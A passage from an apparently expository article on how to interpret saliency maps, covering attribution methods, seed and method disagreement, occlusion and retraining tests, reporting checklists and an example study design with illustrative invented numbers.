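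Randomization is also a much larger change than most users want to detect. An auditor, for example, usually needs to know whether a working network relies on a shortcut. In the watermark experiments by Clark and colleagues, the scores assigned to the watermark depended only slightly on whether the network had learned to use it as a shortcut.

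## What saliency maps can support as evidence

People use the same saliency map to support three different claims. If a network detects pneumonia and its map is brightest over the left lung, a reader might conclude that this trained network relied on the left lung, that networks trained the same way generally do, or that the left lung shows signs of the disease. Each conclusion needs different evidence, and a map that changes after retraining is stronger evidence against some of them than others.

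### Three kinds of claim

| Claim | What undermines it |
|---|---|
| This trained network relied on the region | Sampling noise, software errors, an unsuitable layer or baseline, a method that hardly depends on the weights |
| Networks trained in this way rely on the region | The same problems, plus disagreement between training seeds, and between pretrained weights or architectures if the claim covers several |
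| The region predicts the label in the data or the world | The same problems, plus biased samples and features that always occur together |

In the earlier example of two pixels that are equally bright in every image, one network ended with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another with 0.2 and 0.8. Each network's gradient describes that network correctly, but neither gradient is typical of networks trained in this way. If the starting weights are symmetric around zero, the average weight over many runs is 0.5 for each pixel.

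The average also doesn't show what the pixels mean. Suppose the first pixel shows a disease and the second shows a marker that technicians add whenever they notice the disease. The two pixels are still equal in every image, so the training data, networks and maps are the same as before, and no amount of retraining could reveal which pixel shows the disease.

Disagreement between seeds also weakens some claims about data more than others. If an accurate network really relies on a dog's ears, the ears probably help to predict the label, even if a network trained from another seed relies on the muzzle. But the disagreement rules out concluding that the ears are the only useful part, or the most useful one.

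Sarpong and Commey list claims from applied papers that no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions. One is that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. Another is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. In the earlier example of f(x) = x², an input of 0.5 has a score of 0.25, but raising the input by one unit, to 1.5, raises the output by 2.

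Simulated data let researchers check claims about the world, because they know which features matter. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained networks on tables with 20 features, only ten of which affected the outcome. When the effects were linear, ranking features by the size of the input gradient separated those ten from the rest almost perfectly. However, the gradient was a poor guide to how much each feature contributed to an individual outcome. Integrated Gradients tracked those contributions closely when the baseline was the average input. A method can therefore support one claim about the data but not another. The simulated features were independent of each other, unlike neighbouring pixels, so the results are an optimistic guide to images.

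### Can two different maps both be right?

The argument against saliency maps is that if two equally accurate networks make the same prediction for the same image but their maps differ, the difference must come from accidents of training, because the evidence in the image is the same for both. The maps would therefore not explain the prediction.

The usual reply is that a map explains a network's prediction, not the image, so faithful maps should differ when networks reach the same answer from different evidence. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *Why do explanations fail?* about unstable explanations, which change between similar inputs. They distinguish these from competing explanations, whose parts contradict each other, and incompatible ones, which come from different methods. Instability can be a fault of the method, they write, but a faithful explanation will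 also be unstable if the model's behaviour changes abruptly.

A program can compute a saliency method's formula correctly without identifying what the network relied on. Guided Backpropagation, for example, has an explicit formula, but its maps of photographs hardly change when the network's weights are replaced with random ones. Bove and colleagues' framework, which treats methods defined by an explicit formula as faithful by design, is therefore too lenient for gradient-based methods.

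Logic puzzles show why faithful saliency maps might differ, but also why nobody should assume that they do. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) trained small convolutional networks and transformers on 21 datasets built from AND, OR and XOR rules. If the rule is "A or B" and both are true, either input determines the answer. One network could use A and another B, so their maps could differ and both be correct.

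The datasets also contained inputs that had no effect on the label. Schwenke and Atzmueller counted how often a map scored a needed input below at least one of these irrelevant inputs. They included only networks that classified every test example correctly. Of 14 attribution methods, Integrated Gradients made this error least often, in 25 percent of examples. DeepLIFT made it in 27 percent, Grad-CAM in 49 percent, and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that uses higher derivatives, in 53 percent.

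These error rates could be too low, because the researchers treated negative scores in whichever of three ways gave each method the fewest errors. But a network can classify perfectly while its numerical output still responds slightly to irrelevant inputs, so some of the "errors" may correctly reflect the network's behavior. The puzzles are also much simpler than photographs. Still, if methods misrank inputs this often on tasks with known answers, a difference between two maps needs testing before anyone attributes it to the networks.

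### Testing the marked regions

The direct test is to change the regions that the maps mark and record how each network responds. Suppose networks A and B give the same prediction for an image, but their maps mark different regions. An analyst covers each region in turn, runs both networks, and notes how far the predicted class's logit falls. The numbers in this table are invented.

| A's output, A's region covered | A's output, B's region covered | B's output, A's region covered | B's output, B's region covered | Interpretation |
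|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.0 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −3.8 | Each network depends most on its own marked region, so both maps can be right |
| −4.0 | −1.0 | −3.9 | −1.1 | Both networks depend on A's region, so B's map is misleading |
| −2.1 | −2.0 | −1.9 | −2.2 | The maps differ more than the networks do |
| −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | The evidence is redundant, or both maps are wrong |

The last case needs another test, because a network that can recognize a dog from either its ears or its muzzle gives the same output when only one is covered. Covering both regions, or everything except one, would show whether the marked regions contain what the network needs. Sarpong and Commey describe the two standard measures for this. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when the top features are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those features remain.

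For methods whose scores are meant to add up to a change in output, the infidelity measure gives a more exact comparison. If I is the amount subtracted from the input and φ is the map, then

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

The measure compares the change in output that the map predicts with the change that occurs. In the two-pixel example with both pixels at 1, removing the first pixel lowers the output of the network with weights (0.9, 0.1) by 0.9. That network's own scores, 0.9 and 0.1, predict this exactly. The other network's scores, 0.2 and 0.8, predict a fall of 0.2, for a squared error of 0.49. Removing the second pixel also gives errors of 0 and 0.49. Each map predicts its own network perfectly and the other network badly, as it should when the maps disagree but each is faithful to its own network.

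Partly covered images are unlike the training data, so the model's output may fall because of the patch itself rather than the loss of what it covers. Covering random regions of the same size provides a comparison, and repeating the test with a blurred or average-coloured patch shows how much the result depends on the type of patch.

ROAR (remove and retrain) removes the pixels that a saliency map scores highest from every image in the dataset, then trains a new network on the altered images so that it isn't tested on unfamiliar ones. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the removed pixels carried information that the rest of the image couldn't replace. But this tests the data rather than the network that the map explained, because ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network.

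Retraining can also reintroduce information that masking was meant to remove. When Schwenke and Atzmueller masked low-scoring inputs and retrained, the new networks performed better than the remaining values could explain. Even after allowing for statistical guessing, the average gap was between 4 and 21 percentage points, depending on the attribution method. The networks had apparently learned to infer the class from the pattern of masked inputs.

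### Does stability belong to the model?

Some studies rank architectures by how stable their saliency maps are. In their July 2026 position paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting argue that such rankings have no meaning unless they name the attribution method. They compare this to statistical significance, which depends on the test used.

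Their evidence comes from chest X-rays in five classes. They started three architectures from ImageNet weights, trained only the head for ten epochs (passes through the training data), and then fine-tuned every layer for ten more. For each X-ray, they compared the saliency map from epoch 8 with the one from epoch 19. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three architectures classified correctly at both epochs, so corrected mistakes couldn't explain a change in the map.

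The maps come from Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, which weights each cell of a feature map by its own gradient. The overlap is the intersection over union (IoU) of the areas scoring above 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale. The correlation is the Pearson correlation between the whole maps.

| Architecture | LayerCAM, overlap | Grad-CAM++, overlap | LayerCAM, correlation | Grad-CAM++, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
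| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |

InceptionV3 has the highest overlap with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 has the highest with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 has the lowest overlap with both methods, so this is not the complete reversal that Elangovan and Ting describe. ResNet50V2 also has the highest correlation with both methods, so the ranking depends on the similarity measure at least as much as on the attribution method.

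The reversal also depends on how the paper averages the classes. Tuberculosis makes up 4 percent of the test images but counts for 53 percent of the average. Weighting the classes by their share of the test set instead gives LayerCAM overlaps of about 0.76 for InceptionV3 and 0.74 for DenseNet201. This gap agrees with the difference of 0.019 in the paper's significance test, which the paper rates as negligible. Within individual classes, switching methods changes the order of the two networks only for pneumonia. DenseNet201 is ahead with both methods on normal and COVID-19 images, and InceptionV3 is ahead with both on tuberculosis and lung opacity.

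The choice of method strongly affected some results. For InceptionV3 on COVID-19 images, the overlap was 0.72 with LayerCAM and 0.40 with Grad-CAM++.

The architectures may not have caused the differences in stability. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so another random seed might have changed the stability ranking. The networks also had different amounts left to learn at epoch 8. InceptionV3's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.77 to 0.97 during fine-tuning, while DenseNet201's rose only from 0.935 to 0.941. DenseNet201's maps may have stayed similar because fine-tuning had little effect on the network.

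Saliency maps can also overlap heavily because they mark large areas. Two unrelated regions that each cover 87 percent of an image have an expected IoU of 0.77, about the same as InceptionV3's LayerCAM score. The low correlation of 0.22 for the same maps suggests that wide coverage contributed to their overlap.

Elangovan and Ting answer three objections. The first is that one well-chosen method is enough. They reply that there is no agreed rule for matching methods to architectures. The second is that only accuracy matters, to which they reply that clinicians also need explanations they can trust. The third is that attribution methods measure different things, so they should be expected to disagree. Elangovan and Ting partly accept this and argue that it is why any claim of stability must specify the method.

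That modest conclusion is sound and follows from the formulas even without the experiment. Their practical recommendations need more support. They recommend that papers on explanation stability use at least two methods with different mathematical foundations, and that hospitals prefer architectures, such as DenseNet201, whose stability scores vary little between methods. But a method that ignored the network, such as an edge detector, would be perfectly stable during fine-tuning. Without a test of faithfulness, stable maps are a weak reason to choose an architecture. Their proposal that medical device makers tell regulators which attribution method they use, and validate again if they change it, seems sensible and doesn't depend on the ranking.

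### When two methods disagree

Practitioners often see attribution methods disagree and have no standard way to respond. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. (Elangovan and Ting cite the second figure as 84 percent of users in a large practitioner study.)

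In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of explanations for a network that predicts a criminal defendant's risk score from seven features. When participants saw a disagreement between the two explanations, they chose KernelSHAP in 67 percent of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7 percent. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky if the purpose is to find out whether a network relies on something unexpected.

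Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fitted the model. The samples are small, but the answers show little sign of an established procedure.

Disagreement between explanation methods can be hard to interpret when some methods score larger parts of an image than others. On photographs, Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, but only 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole image segments, while the other two scored single pixels, so the gap could reflect the size of the units as much as the methods.

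Sarpong and Commey propose a four-step check before anyone reports a disagreement:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and score the same kind of unit, such as pixels or segments.
2. Compare the baselines and the ways in which each method represents a missing feature.
3. Estimate each method's numerical error by running it again with many more samples or steps.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the first three steps don't reveal a difference.

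The second step can explain a complete change in ranking. An example is f = x₁ + x₂ at the point (1, 2.5), with an average input of (0, 2).

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | 1 | 2.5 | x₂ |
| Integrated Gradients, average baseline | 1 | 0.5 | x₁ |

In their simulations, Koenen and Wright attribute most of the disagreement between saliency methods to the methods' baselines. With standard preprocessing, most methods other than plain gradients gave scores that were correlated across examples, even when they ranked the features of a single example differently.

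The check works poorly for methods from different families. For example, it can never identify a real disagreement between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, because only Integrated Gradients needs a baseline and so the second step will always find a difference. Sarpong and Commey accept this limitation. They hold that disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same choices. Their view conflicts with Elangovan and Ting's call for validation across methods with different foundations. The region tests can avoid this conflict by letting an analyst compare how well both maps predict the network's response to the same changes.

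The check is most useful for comparing the same method in two programs, where every choice should match. The conflicting Integrated Gradients maps of heart recordings had the same declared baseline and number of steps, so a difference would probably remain after the check and suggest that the software caused it.

### What a paper should report

Sarpong and Commey's checklist has ten items. Five define the question and the calculation: the model and output, the unit and display of the scores, the baseline, the treatment of missing features, and the path or sampling plan. The other five are the method's mathematical guarantees, its numerical error and seeds, a randomization test, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

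The checklist covers the architecture and training data but omits two sources of variation, the exact release of the weights and the library version. Its example of a complete report describes the model as a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier, which could mean any of several releases with different behaviour. A study that uses saliency maps should therefore state at least the weights release and the library version.

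| Item | Example of a sufficient description |
|---|---|
| Weights | Architecture, name and version of the pretrained weights, which layers were trained further, and a link to the final weights |
| Task | Pneumonia against no pneumonia, with the dataset and its version |
| Target output | Logit for "pneumonia", before softmax |
| Layer, if the method uses one | Output of the last convolutional block, after the ReLU |
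| Baseline, if the method uses one | Black image, converted with the same normalization as the input |
| Numerical settings | 200 path steps, with the error against 2,000 steps |
| Software | Name and version of the attribution library, the framework and any package that calls the library |
| Seeds | Seeds for all training runs, and separate seeds for methods that sample |
| Display | Treatment of signs and colour channels, capping, rescaling and enlargement |

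The number of training runs belongs in the main text. Without it, a reader who sees one heatmap cannot tell whether it is typical of several trained networks or comes from the only one trained.

### A small crossed design

Varying several factors together shows which claims a map can support. Suppose a team trains a pneumonia classifier from two sets of pretrained weights, with two seeds each, and applies the same attribution method to all four networks in two libraries. This gives eight maps per X-ray, or 28 pairs of maps, 12 of which differ in only one factor.

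The similarity scores below are invented and represent rank correlations averaged over many X-rays. Maps of different patients from the same network are assumed to score 0.20.

| Only difference | Scores of the four pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Seed | 0.84, 0.83 (weights P); 0.58, 0.59 (weights Q) | 0.71 |
| Pretrained weights | 0.41, 0.40 (seed 1); 0.44, 0.43 (seed 2) | 0.42 |

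The maps agree across libraries, so software isn't a concern here. The average similarity across seeds is 0.71, but it differs between the two sets of pretrained weights. On a scale where 0 percent is the similarity between maps for different patients and 100 percent is perfect agreement, networks that started from P reach 79 percent and those that started from Q reach 48 percent. Changing the pretrained weights lowers the similarity more than changing the seed. If the region tests confirm the maps, the team could tentatively describe what networks fine-tuned from P rely on, but shouldn't extend that description to networks fine-tuned from Q.

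Other results would allow different claims. The scores in the next table are also invented, for a method that passes a randomization test and networks that respond as expected when the marked regions are covered.

| Library differs | Seed differs | Pretrained weights differ | Strongest claim about the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.82 | Networks trained in this way rely on the region, whether they start from P or Q |
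| 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.40 | Networks that start from the same weights rely on similar regions, so the claim must name the weights |
| 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.33 | This particular network relied on the region |
| 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.82 | None, until the team finds out which library computes the intended method |

In the last row, each library gives consistent maps for all four networks, but the libraries disagree with each other. A team that used only one library would see consistent maps and might never notice the disagreement.

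Even the first row doesn't establish that the highlighted region shows pneumonia. All four networks could have learned the same marker from the same hospital's X-rays. The team would need other evidence, such as X-rays from hospitals that don't use the marker, or a comparison of networks trained with and without the region.

Two seeds are also too few for a firm conclusion, because they provide only one pair of networks for each set of weights. Using the second library only measures the same pair again. Five seeds would provide ten pairs for each set of weights, but would require training ten networks instead of four. Comparing the libraries needs no extra training, so a team with little computing time can check the software on a single saved network and use the rest of its time to train networks with more seeds. If the seeds still disagree, averaging the maps can bring out what the networks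 share.
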